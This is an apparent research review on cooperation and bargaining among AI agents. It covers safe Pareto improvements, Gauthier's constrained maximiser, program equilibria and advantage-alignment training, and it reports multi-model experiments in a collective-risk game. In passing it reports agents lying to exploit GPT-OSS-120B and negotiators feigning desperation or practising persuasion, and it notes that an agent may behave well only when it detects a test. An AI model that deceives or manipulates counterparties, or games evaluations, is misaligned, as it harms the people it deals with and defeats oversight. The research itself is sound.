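In its current research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but not with overwhelming probability. Early systems or their developers might make commitments that rule out these improvements, or give other parties reasons to refuse them. The center plans to test whether current models endorse such commitments and whether they reason correctly about the alternatives. Anecdotally, it has so far found models mostly poor at conceptual reasoning on the subject.

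An agent may still have a reason to opt out of a change that leaves everyone better off than under their original strategies. For example, suppose the two towns' agents each add a clause saying that if they clash and both have the clause, they will use a lottery with a 25 per cent chance of site A, 37.5 per cent of site B and 37.5 per cent of no station. This lottery pays the towns 2 and 1 on average, exactly what each would have got by giving in completely. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) calls this kind of arrangement renegotiation and shows that, under certain assumptions, each agent would prefer to adopt a version that leaves no agent worse off than if that agent had conceded fully.

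If the towns insist exactly as often as before, the clause raises their average payoffs from 2.86 and 1.33 to 3.14 and 1.48. But a town now loses no more from a clash than from giving in, so neither has a reason to be flexible. If both respond by insisting every time, they get 2 and 1, which is worse for both than having no clause.

One question in the agenda is therefore what each party would need to know about the other's demands before taking part in a safe Pareto improvement. One possible condition is that an agent makes the same demands it would make if its partner didn't take part. A stricter one is that it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that its partner wouldn't take part. An agent that demands 60 per cent of a resource from everybody, but would have demanded only 50 per cent without the prospect of a safe Pareto improvement, meets the first condition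 but not the second. The center has not settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

The existing results also assume that agents commit simultaneously, that they don't expect those who opt out to bargain harder against them, and that they can verify how a partner would have acted in other circumstances. The last assumption is especially demanding because an agent has to inspect its partner's decision procedure as well as its behaviour. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards, which may be easier to arrange.

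### What an agent has to know to compromise

To compromise sensibly, an agent needs to know what it gets if the talks fail, what the possible deals are worth to its partner, and whether the partner is overstating its demands. An owner can supply some of this information, but the agent has to work out the rest.

The fallback is the easiest to supply, because the owner can tell a selling agent not to accept less than $80. Even so, training can teach an agent to ignore the limit. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that fine-tuning made a model selective about the deals it accepted, but reinforcement learning then made it less selective. The reward for utility was zero both when the model sensibly walked away and when it accepted a deal below its limit, so this reward did not favour walking away. The paper suggests penalising bad deals explicitly.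 If the owner doesn't know the fallback, the agent needs the skill to estimate it, for example by judging what other buyers might pay.

The partner may lie when it declares its payoffs. Suppose the towns agree to use whichever lottery maximises the Nash product, and the second town claims that site A is worth 0.5 to it rather than 1. The chance of A falls from two thirds to one third, and the second town's true average payoff rises from 1.33 to 1.67. This lie doesn't affect a plain coin toss, which doesn't use the declared payoffs. But a coin toss tempts each side to propose the most extreme option it can get into the draw.

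Detecting overstatement is the hardest part to replace with a rule. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) cites a study by Bianchi and colleagues in which tactics such as pretending to be desperate improved language models' payoffs by 20 per cent. Agents can feign principles as well as needs. A selfish agent for the first town could claim to care only about the sum, and one for the second town only about equality. An agent could check whether its partner keeps to the same standard when another would benefit the partner more. This requires a record of past dealings but little insight into the partner's mind. An agent dealing with a stranger has no such record, so it has to judge whether the stranger is honest, as a generous agent does when asked for a favour.

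An agent that knows its partner's payoffs isn't necessarily good at exploiting that partner. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave language models information about what the other side wanted. The models represented these preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but they didn't reliably get better deals. The final agreements depended far more on the opening offers than on how much each side valued each item. So, at least for the models they tested, developers could supply a partner's payoffs to help an agent compromise without making it much better at exploitation. That might change if the agent were further trained to use the information.

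### How training changes concession and fairness

Language models not specially trained to negotiate seem fairly willing to concede. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises an experiment in which groups of people and groups of models earned similar total surpluses in bargaining games. The models made cautious proposals that their partners usually accepted, while people conceded less and had more proposals refused.

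Models are less accommodating when they judge how fair a division is. In *Outraged AI* (2025), people and models could pay to punish unequal divisions. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment jumped as soon as a 15:15 split became 16:14, then stayed high. It also depended less on the cost than people's did. The models tested, including GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are now old, but *Fair Like Us?* (2026) also found that models apply stricter standards than people, with a stronger preference for envy-free divisions, in which nobody would rather have another person's share. An agent with standards this strict could easily reject a deal that would benefit both sides.

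Training an agent with reinforcement learning on its own payoff tends to make it concede less. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) uses games in which two players ask for shares of several kinds of item. If their requests for an item exceed the supply, they split it in proportion to their requests. Suppose there are 10 hats, worth 10 each to the first player and 1 to the second, and 10 books with the values reversed. If each player asks only for the items it values more, both earn 100. If both ask for everything, each gets half of everything and earns 55. A player that asks for everything while the other asks only for the items it values more earns 105, so each player is always tempted to ask for everything.

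With ordinary reinforcement learning, all the open models that Piche and colleagues trained ended up with the greedy payoffs. The trained agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, when it ran at low reasoning effort. The greed was unintended and arose because several agents were each learning to maximise their own reward. A training method that taught reciprocity restored much of the cooperation.

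Two projects from 2026 trained models to get better deals. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes a 30-billion-parameter model that went from naive bargaining to sophisticated persuasion. It extracted more than twice as much surplus as much larger models, including a version of GPT-5.4. The small models in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* became more selective about conceding. When haggling over second-hand goods, they started from a lower price and moved from it more slowly. Phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" became more common, appearing in 13.3 per cent of their messages. An agent trained this way may protect its owner from a bad deal, but it has also practised persuasion and the language of commitment, which it could use to exploit others.

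*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that the choice of training signal can't reliably make negotiators fair, and that a separate mechanism should enforce fairness while the agent is in use. That is a strong conclusion given that the paper also cites a study in which a better training curriculum brought outcomes close to equal. But a separate mechanism has a clear advantage for anyone worried about exploitation, because it doesn't require the model to practise bargaining.

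Concession rules of this kind predate language models. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) traces them to 1998 work by Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in which a formula calculated the next offer from the deadline and the partner's behaviour. For instance, a seller that starts at $100 with a limit of $80 and has ten rounds left could lower its price by $2 each round. The freight system in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession* uses a fixed program for every number and lets the language model write only the messages, so neither flattery nor a threat invented by the model can change the price. But a rule that ignores the buyer's behaviour can lose the seller money while posing no risk to the buyer, who can work out the $2 pattern, wait ten rounds and pay $80.

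## Cooperating without being exploited

An agent that gives in to any buyer who waits long enough is harmless, but its owner will soon replace it. The Cooperative AI Foundation doubts that anyone would deploy a purely altruistic agent that others can exploit, so its call for research on propensities asks applicants to distinguish cooperativeness from pure altruism. The foundation wants dispositions that lead to mutually beneficial outcomes even when some partners are "exploiter agents".

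Premise 4 contains the same test. An agent with a fixed positive weight on its partner's payoff fails it, because a selfish partner can take half a point from the agent in every round. To pass, an agent has to cooperate with some partners and not with others, so it needs information about them. If getting that information takes skill at reading others, then training the disposition also trains the skill that work on dispositions was meant to avoid.

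### What each strategy has to know

| Strategy | What the agent has to know | How a selfish partner can still gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Nothing | By defecting every time |
| Tit-for-tat | The partner's last move | By defecting once, or in the last round |
| Trust a good reputation | The partner's record with others | By changing its name |
| Recognise the partner's type | Whether the partner will reciprocate | By passing for a cooperator |
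| Read the partner's program | The partner's code | By hiding part of the code |
| Shape the partner's learning | How the partner learns from what happens to it | By never changing its ways |

Tit-for-tat protects an agent better than always cooperating does, and it requires remembering only the partner's last move. Over 100 rounds against a partner that always defects, it loses half a point in the first round and nothing afterwards, whereas an unconditional cooperator loses 50. It also can't exploit anyone, because it defects only after its partner has defected. It therefore never defects more often than its partner does and never finishes with the higher total.

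But tit-for-tat works only if the same partner comes back and the agent can see what that partner did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a case from David Hume in which cooperation fails. Two neighbours grow corn, one crop is ripe today and the other will be ripe tomorrow, and each farmer would gain from the other's help. The farmer with the later crop has to help first, so he has to predict whether his neighbour will help in return. The neighbour needs no such insight because he can copy what the first farmer did. The first farmer expects no gratitude, so he stays at home, and both lose their harvests.

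Reputations would let an agent ask others about a potential partner instead of predicting how that partner will behave. Checking a record takes less insight than judging a partner, but the record has to show whom an agent refused to work for and why. Suppose a courier agent refuses to work for a customer that has cheated three other couriers. If the record shows only that the courier refused a job, the courier looks unreliable, and agents that avoid unreliable partners will avoid it. A cheat can also start again under a new name or file false complaints against its competitors.

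### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

When there is no record of past behavior and no second round, the agent has to judge what kind of partner it is facing. In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) argued that a purely self-interested person who can judge partners this way has reason to become trustworthy. He was answering Thomas Hobbes's "Foole", who accepts that it is rational to make agreements but asks why anyone should keep one when breaking it is to their advantage.

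Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever is best for itself. A constrained maximiser keeps to fair and mutually beneficial arrangements if it expects its partner to keep to them too, even when it could gain by breaking them. With everyone else, it acts like a straightforward maximiser. Neither cares about its partner. If the constrained maximiser does better, it is because others let it into agreements that they would not make with a known cheat.

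Whether it does better depends on how well agents recognise each other. Adding 0.5 to each payoff in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma and halving the result gives a lone cooperator 0, two defectors 0.25 each, two cooperators 0.75 each and a lone defector 1. Suppose half the agents are constrained maximisers, half are selfish, and they meet at random for a single round. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a selfish agent fools a constrained maximiser into cooperating and exploits it. Otherwise, both agents defect.

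Every agent can count on 0.25. A constrained maximiser meets its own kind half the time, and then has a chance *p* of gaining another 0.5. The other half of the time it has a chance *q* of losing its 0.25. A selfish agent gains 0.75 whenever it fools a constrained maximiser. On average they get:

Constrained: 0.25 + ½ × 0.5*p* − ½ × 0.25*q* = 0.25 + 0.25*p* − 0.125*q*

Selfish: 0.25 + ½ × 0.75*q* = 0.25 + 0.375*q*

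The constrained maximiser does better when 0.25*p* exceeds 0.5*q*, that is, when *p* is more than twice *q*. If constrained maximisers find each other 80 per cent of the time and selfish agents fool them 20 per cent of the time, constrained maximisers average 0.425 and selfish agents 0.325. If selfish agents fool them 60 per cent of the time instead, constrained maximisers average 0.375 and selfish agents 0.475.

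Becoming more trusting doesn't help by itself, because it raises *q* along with *p*. An agent that always cooperates has *p* = *q* = 1, a ratio of only 1. The disposition pays only if the agent has some means of telling partners apart, and the means has to be better when cooperators are rare. If they make up a share *r* of the population, the same steps give

*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/(2*r*)

which is 1.5 when nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser, 6 when one agent in ten is, and 51 when one in a hundred is. The first developer to release such an agent would need it to be an extremely good judge of partners, or would need some other way of arranging for it to meet its own kind.

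Taken literally, premise 4 requires only that outcomes improve, and even the most exploitable disposition can improve them. When half the population cooperates unconditionally, the cooperators average 0.375 and the selfish agents 0.625, whereas everyone would get 0.25 in a population of defectors. But an owner choosing between the two kinds of agent would pick the selfish one because it does better, so the improvement is unlikely to last where owners are free to switch. It is therefore more useful to apply the stricter test of whether the disposition benefits the agents that have it.

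### What the critics say

Looking trustworthy while being selfish would be better still. Derek Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, recalls making this objection and being told that people are too "translucent" to manage it, because their intentions show at least sometimes while they are negotiating. That reply is about people and can't be assumed to hold for software. A language model's friendly messages may largely reflect the text it learned from and be a poor guide to what it will do once the other side has paid.

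Parfit's main objection to Gauthier is that it can be irrational to act on a disposition that is worth having. Gauthier judges an act by the disposition behind it, so if being trustworthy is in a person's interests, keeping a promise is rational even when breaking it would benefit them more. Parfit applies this reasoning to threats. He imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One keeps trying to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb, and the other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then the bomber, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless the other man gives him a coconut. On Gauthier's early view, it is rational for the other man to refuse, even though he will die.

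Gauthier accepted this at first, then revised his view. He now said that it is rational to act on a disposition only if the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made its life go better. Parfit then changed the story so that ignoring threats had already saved the islander's life once. Acquiring the disposition did make his life go better, so under the revised view he must still refuse the coconut. Gauthier could revise his view again and require that having the disposition is in the agent's interests *now*. That would resolve the coconut case, but his view would no longer support the case he cared about most, trustworthiness, which benefits people while they negotiate and may stop benefiting them once the other side has done its part. If someone could break a promise "secretly and swiftly", it would be rational to do so under the new version.

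Gauthier also argued that people would do better if they accepted his theory of rationality instead of the standard one, and that the standard theory therefore recommends the change. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, since the two contradict each other, and if the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter what it recommends. Gauthier later dropped this form of the argument and defended his view directly.

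Much of this dispute matters less when a developer installs the disposition, because the developer doesn't have to convince the agent that keeping each promise is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point, that conditional strategies are more convincing as designs for agents than as advice to someone already facing the choice. But Parfit's point about timing still applies. An agent may be trustworthy during the negotiation and different by the time it has to deliver, because it has revised its aims or its owner has retrained it. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists how well cooperative propensities survive further optimisation among the research questions it would like to fund.

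If other people can read an agent's dispositions, the agent gains by being disposed to keep its promises, because others will believe them. It may also gain by being disposed to carry out its threats, for the same reason. So Gauthier's argument, taken purely as advice on which dispositions benefit an agent, supports some forms of coercion as well as cooperation.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined the calculation by allowing for accidental exploitation, for instance when one constrained maximiser recognises another that fails to recognise it. With the payoffs used here, such accidents raise the constrained maximisers' average, because the accidental defector gets 0.75 more than if both defected, while the victim gets only 0.25 less. Franssen's more serious objection is that the argument covers only a single actor entering a population of simple rule-followers,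 not a population in which everyone chooses rationally.

When *p*/*q* is 3, the formula implies that constrained maximisers do better than selfish agents only if they make up more than a quarter of the population. If agents switch to whatever is doing better, cooperation will spread when constrained maximisers start above a quarter and decline when they start below it. The formula doesn't explain how they would reach a quarter in the first place, which is a gap in the theory as it applies to people. With AI agents, a company that supplies a large share of those in some market could perhaps raise constrained maximisers above a quarter with one update.

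### Reading the partner's program

Unlike Hume's farmers, agents that are programs can show each other their code. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Danielson treated a player as a program that other programs may read and run. A very simple one follows the rule "if my partner's code is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise, defect". On the original payoffs, two copies score 1 each. If one owner submits a different program, that owner gets at most 0, so neither owner gains by switching. Game theorists call such a pair a program equilibrium.

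The result is remarkable because it makes cooperation stable in a single round between entirely selfish owners. In Gauthier's terms, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0. The program has no theory of mind and nothing resembling a judgement of character. It doesn't need these psychological skills because transparency lets it compare the two files directly.

The simple version, though, is so strict that one extra space in the partner's code makes it defect. A more flexible program could run its partner's code to see what the partner will do, but two programs that each wait to copy the other would simulate each other forever. One solution is for each program to cooperate outright with a probability of 5 per cent, and otherwise to run its partner and copy the partner's move. The chain of simulations then stops after 20 steps on average, and two such programs always cooperate with each other. Against a program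 that always defects, the 5 per cent chance of cooperating loses an average of 0.025 points a game.

Danielson wrote approximations of two conditional cooperators. One was Gauthier's constrained maximiser. The other, Danielson's own "reciprocal cooperation", cooperates only if its partner would return cooperation *and* would answer defection with defection. Both cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against unconditional defectors. With an unconditional cooperator, the constrained maximiser cooperates and gets 1, while the reciprocal cooperator defects, because its partner won't retaliate, and gets 1.5.

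Danielson's program is the better one by the standard of self-interest, which counts against the hope that reciprocity rules out exploitation. An agent that can recognise partners well enough to avoid cheats can also pick out harmless partners to exploit. It needs some further motive to leave them alone. The kind of guilt that Hughes and colleagues gave their agents would provide one, since it penalises an agent for getting ahead of a cooperator.

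Much of this may not apply to language models. Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy or compare them, but nobody can reliably predict from those billions of numbers how the model will treat a partner. Two agents could in principle prove to each other that they run the same model with the same instructions, but owners often want to keep their instructions private. If a seller's agent has been told not to go below $80, the proof would reveal that figure to the buyer, who would then have no reason to offer more than $80.

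### Learning to reciprocate

Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, objects that Gauthier never explains how agents come to internalise constrained maximisation. In a machine, training would have to instil it, but ordinary reinforcement learning tends to teach defection instead. An agent can learn that defecting raises its immediate reward, but because the method treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment, it ignores that the agent's defection also teaches the partner to defect. Piche and colleagues trace this result to 1996 experiments in which small networks learning the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tended to end up always defecting.

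Opponent shaping was the first influential answer. In 2018 Foerster and colleagues published LOLA, a method in which each agent's update accounts for how its own actions will change what the other agent learns. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. However, the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. A language model with 7 billion parameters would need about 490 billion times as much computation as a network with 10,000, so nobody can train one this way.

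Opponent shaping comes closer than anything else in the earlier table to training an agent in manipulation. Its purpose is to change what the partner learns, and whether the partner benefits depends on what the shaper wants. Piche and colleagues mention ShapeLLM, a 2025 version for language models by Segura and colleagues, in which agents playing repeated matrix games could steer their opponents into exploitable positions.

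Advantage alignment, which Duque and colleagues introduced for small networks, gets a similar effect without modelling the partner's learning step by step. An "advantage" is how much better an action turns out than the agent's average result from the same position. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens each action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage alignment adds a second term, so that the action at time *t* gets the weight

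A₁(*t*) + βγ × A₂(*t*) × S(*t*)

where A₂ is the partner's advantage, γ is the discount factor, β sets the strength of the term, and S(*t*) is the sum of the agent's own past advantages, with recent ones counting most. If things have been going well for the agent, S is positive and training strengthens actions that help the partner. If they have been going badly, S is negative and training strengthens actions that hurt it. The derivation assumes that the partner favours actions that have a high expected value for it, so this pattern makes treating the agent well more attractive.

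In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that usually defects lowers its own payoff by 0.5 and raises its partner's by 1.5 when it cooperates once. If we ignore later rounds and set β and γ to 1, the weight on cooperating is −0.5 + 1.5S, so training strengthens cooperation when S is above one third and weakens it when S is below. The result is roughly tit-for-tat, although the rule doesn't explicitly include that strategy.

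Piche and colleagues adapted the method to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, and trained the model against current and earlier versions of itself. They used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with neutral labels for the moves, the item-splitting game described earlier, and a new game with conversation, in which each player privately gets a rock-paper-scissors hand. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, then proposes how many coins to take. Both do best over time if they tell the truth and let the winner take all the coins. After each round, the game reveals the hands and the proposals.

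In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained models cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and lost only the first round to a defector. The average scores per round in the other two games, over eight training runs, are below. In the coin game, the greedy agents were trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the unconditional cooperators were trained on the sum of both players' rewards.

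| Pairing | Splitting items | Splitting coins, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two unconditional cooperators | about 128 each | 49.9 each |
| Unconditional cooperator with greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two advantage-alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage-alignment agent with greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
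| Advantage-alignment agent with unconditional cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

This is the best evidence for premise 4 so far. The unconditional cooperators do worse against a greedy agent than greedy agents do against each other, while the advantage-alignment agents lose almost nothing by comparison and still get most of the benefit of cooperating among themselves. Piche and colleagues also froze a trained agent and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a new agent to do as well as possible against it, and the new agent learned to cooperate. By contrast, the agents that learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B started doing so after only about 50 steps, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock.

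The last row of the table is less welcome because it shows that the advantage-alignment agents did better, on average, than the unconditional cooperators they met, as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does. Part of this gap comes from two of the eight training runs, which failed and ended in greedy play. If those two behaved like ordinary greedy agents, the other six averaged about 43 against the cooperators' 44 in the coin game, which is clumsy cooperation rather than exploitation. In the item game the same estimate gives 131 to 114, so even the successful runs seem to have taken some advantage of partners that never retaliated, which the training rule gives them no reason to avoid.

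These agents learn to influence their partners by punishing greed. In one conversation that Piche and colleagues reproduce, an agent answers a greedy proposal with a greedy one of its own and returns to cooperating once its partner does. But the agents get little practice at detecting lies, because the game reveals every lie at the end of the round and an agent only has to remember what happened. In most real negotiations, the seller never finds out what the buyer would have paid, so an agent trained on them would have more to gain from learning to detect bluffs and perhaps to make them.

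Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat style worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two richer games, so the training does seem to add something. But the training is fragile. Every run without the extra term became greedy, and all three attempts to train a different model, Olmo3 7B Instruct, broke down into malformed text. The method also needs the partner's rewards during training, though not afterwards. These are easy to get when a developer trains an agent against copies of itself, but much harder when the partners belong to other companies. All the games had two players.

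### Leaving recognition to others

An agent doesn't have to be a good judge of partners if somebody else can judge them for it. The probabilities *p* and *q* in Gauthier's calculation can come from a certificate as well as from the agent's own insight. Suppose a marketplace tests agents and certifies 90 per cent of the conditional cooperators and, by mistake, 30 per cent of the selfish agents, and conditional cooperators cooperate with anyone who has a certificate. The ratio of the two rates is 3, so conditional cooperation is advantageous whenever conditional cooperators make up more than a quarter of the market, and they only need to be able to check a certificate.

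The certificate has to show that an agent cooperates only with other certified agents, because an uncertified cheat can't exploit that information. If it instead showed that an agent is kind to everyone, cheats could use the public list of certified agents to find victims.

Someone still has to test the agent, and an agent that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only then. But this moves the skill of spotting cheats to an evaluator who takes no part in the bargaining, which helps if the aim is to avoid making the agents themselves better at exploitation. The certificate must also hold at delivery as well as during negotiation. Parfit's promise-breaker was honest while negotiating, and a certificate for one model is little evidence about the model its owner replaces it with. The partner would have to check again on delivery, or the certificate would have to lapse with every update.

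Records take fewer resources than tests, but they are only as reliable as the identities they are attached to. If agents can change names freely, a cheat can take a new one after every deal. It helps to require a deposit that an agent forfeits when caught cheating. Defecting in the original Prisoner's Dilemma gains 0.5 whatever the partner does, so if the marketplace catches every cheat, a deposit above 0.5 removes the reason to cheat. If it catches one cheat in four, the deposit has to exceed 2. A deposit that large may keep out small honest traders who can't tie up the money.

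A fully enforceable contract works the same way. If the penalty for every defection exceeds the gain, selfish agents cooperate too, and nobody needs to train a disposition. This reply is therefore limited, because outside help makes premise 4 easier to satisfy but, when it is good enough, also makes the project less necessary. A cooperative disposition is most useful where agents can find out whom they are dealing with but nobody can enforce what they do. For example, two agents arranging a $3 delivery could quickly check each other's certificates, but neither owner would go to court over so little money.

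## Cooperation and strategic skill in today's language models

Certificates and deposits would matter less if agents already cooperated without them, and in some experiments language models seem to do so. Premise 2 says that an agent's disposition can change while its skills stay fixed. Whether these experiments support that premise depends on why the models cooperate. If a model cooperates only because it plays badly, it has no separate disposition to preserve, and making it more skilled will also make it less cooperative.

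In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in 3,950 games played by five production models. They chose one model from each developer, picking the kind a company might plausibly use to run many agents at once.

### Six players and a shared target

Each of six players starts with 40 units and pays 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, every player keeps whatever it hasn't paid. If the pool falls short, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining money with probability *p*. Players who split the target equally each pay 20, or 2 a round.

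If everyone pays an equal share, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average, which is 36 at a 10 per cent risk and 4 at a 90 per cent risk. Paying therefore leaves the group better off only when the risk is above 50 per cent.

The choice is different for a single agent that expects the other five to pay 20 each. If it gives weight *a* to each of their payoffs, paying its share is worth 20 + 100*a*. If it pays nothing, the group misses the target, and the choice is worth (1 − *p*)(40 + 100*a*). A selfish agent should pay when the risk *p* is above 50 per cent, an agent with *a* = 0.5 when it is above 22 per cent, and one with *a* = 1 when it is above 14 per cent. So an agent that contributes steadily at most risk levels may be doing so because it cares about the others and expects them to pay, rather than by mistake.

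Payments are harder to justify when *p* is zero, because there is no disaster to prevent, or when the pool has already reached 120 or can no longer reach it. In these situations, a payment costs the player money and helps nobody, so neither kindness nor fear of risk can explain it.

Huynh and colleagues first had six copies of the same model play together at eleven risk levels. The table shows the average total that each copy paid at three of those levels, and how often the groups reached the target across all eleven.

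| Model | No risk | 10% risk | 90% risk | Groups reaching the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% |

Every model except Grok paid roughly an equal share at every positive risk level, and every model except Luna also paid when there was no risk. People respond much more to the risk. Huynh and colleagues note that when people played by these rules in an earlier study, half the groups succeeded when the risk was 90 per cent and none did when it was 10 per cent.

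Some models played very poorly in ways the success rates don't show. Grok's groups filled the pool in the seventh round on average, and then each copy paid in another 13 units. Qwen's copies nearly always paid 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so their groups typically finished 12 units short. At a 90 per cent risk, keeping those last 2 units reduced each copy's expected payoff from 20 to 2.2.

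### Knowing the answer and acting on it

In some games, Huynh and colleagues also questioned one of the players in separate calls that didn't affect its play. All five models answered every question about the rules correctly. A harder question was whether a player makes more money on average by paying 2 every round and reaching the target or by paying nothing and missing it. Claude was right every time, Gemini 99 per cent of the time and Luna 84 per cent. At a 10 per cent risk, these three nearly always answered that paying nothing was better, but the copies that gave this answer still paid an average of 20.1 units, almost the same as the average of 20.3 at a 90 per cent risk.

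This doesn't quite prove that the models knew the best move and ignored it. The question included both outcomes and a request to compare them, but the prompt for a move included neither. An extremely cautious player could also accept that paying nothing has the higher average payoff and still prefer a certain 20. However, a player that values money by its square root, which is already fairly risk-averse, would still pay nothing at a 10 per cent risk.

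The original instructions never told the models what they should try to achieve. They did call the pool a "climate account" and include the statement that the group "must" reach its target. Replacing such phrases with neutral ones made little difference to most models. Huynh and colleagues then added an opening paragraph telling each player that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The average payments became:

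| Model | No risk | 10% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

This is some of the best evidence for premise 2 in existing models. Claude and Gemini almost stopped paying at zero risk once they were given a goal, even though their networks, and therefore their abilities, had not changed. They were evidently already able to identify these payments as useless, but had made them anyway when they had not been given a goal.

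The result doesn't show that the models had been kind before, because an agent that cared only about the group would also have paid nothing at zero risk. Huynh and colleagues point out that they didn't test an instruction to maximise the group's payoff, so they can't tell whether the models responded to the goal's selfishness or to being given any goal. If Claude also stopped paying at zero risk when told to care only about the group, its original payments would look more like a habit than generosity. An instruction also lasts only while it is in the prompt, whereas premise 2 is about dispositions that developers could build into an agent.

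### Playing beside fixed partners

A model that plays only with copies of itself may look cooperative without having to respond to anyone. Huynh and colleagues therefore had one model at a time play with five scripted partners. When the partners never pay, the pool can't reach 120, and when they always pay 4, it gets there without the model's help. In both cases, the model does best by paying nothing. The table shows each model's total payment and, in brackets, how much of it the model paid after the outcome was certain.

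| Model | Correct answers on which plan earns more | Partners never pay | Partners always pay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 7.8 (0.1) | 15.3 (1.1) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 99% | 13.9 (0.2) | 10.9 (0.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84% | 8.5 (0.0) | 4.5 (0.0) |
| Qwen3-235B | 33% | 29.9 (12.1) | 20.4 (8.1) |
| Grok 4.20 | 46% | 30.7 (11.1) | 32.9 (16.2) |

No model consistently found the best reply. The models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, some of whom paid 2 a round, and in all 186 the best reply happened to be paying an equal share. Early payments are understandable because the models didn't know that their partners were following a script. That doesn't explain the payments they made after the outcome was certain, although some of these may be arithmetic errors, since the models had to add up the pool themselves.

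The two models that did worst on the question also wasted the most money, which suggests that much of their apparent generosity came from incompetence. Qwen even paid more when its partners never paid than when they paid their share.

Luna benefited most from generous partners, although Claude and Gemini answered more questions correctly. In groups with five copies of Grok, a single copy of Luna paid 10.5, compared with 14.6 for Gemini and 16.1 for Claude. Gemini and Claude saved money mostly by stopping once the pool was full, which cost nobody anything. Luna saved mostly by paying less while the pool was still short, which left more for its partners to pay. A model's ability to say which plan earns more therefore didn't predict how much it would free-ride on others.

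Careful play could also fail in mixed groups. Groups of six Gemini copies always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini copies and one Qwen reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because the Gemini copies had paid exactly enough to succeed if nobody dropped out. Groups of five Claude copies, which tend to pay slightly more than needed, and one Qwen reached it in all 30 games.

### Which models would spread

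Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their games to simulate companies gradually replacing their agents with whichever models earn more. In a population of six agents, all playing in the same group, the model that contributes least always earns most, because everyone faces the same disaster. This favoured Qwen, which over the long run made up the population 89 per cent of the time at a 10 per cent risk of disaster, 66 per cent at a 50 per cent risk and 47 per cent at a 90 per cent risk. At a 90 per cent risk, selection reduced the share of groups reaching the target to 47 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for a model picked at random.

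In a population of 30 agents that met in random groups of six, Gemini won almost completely at risks of 50 and 90 per cent, though Qwen still led at 10 per cent. At a 90 per cent risk, a Qwen in a group with five Geminis earns 9.5 on average, slightly more than the 9.2 each Gemini earns. But in a population of 29 Geminis and one Qwen, a Gemini meets the Qwen only 5 times in 29. The rest of the time it earns 20, so its average is 18.1. Companies that compare this with Qwen's 9.5 will switch to Gemini.

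The winner at moderate and high risk changed from Qwen to Gemini once the population reached seven or eight agents. Different models can also win if companies respond only weakly to payoffs or if one of the five models is unavailable, so the results are less stable than they may look.

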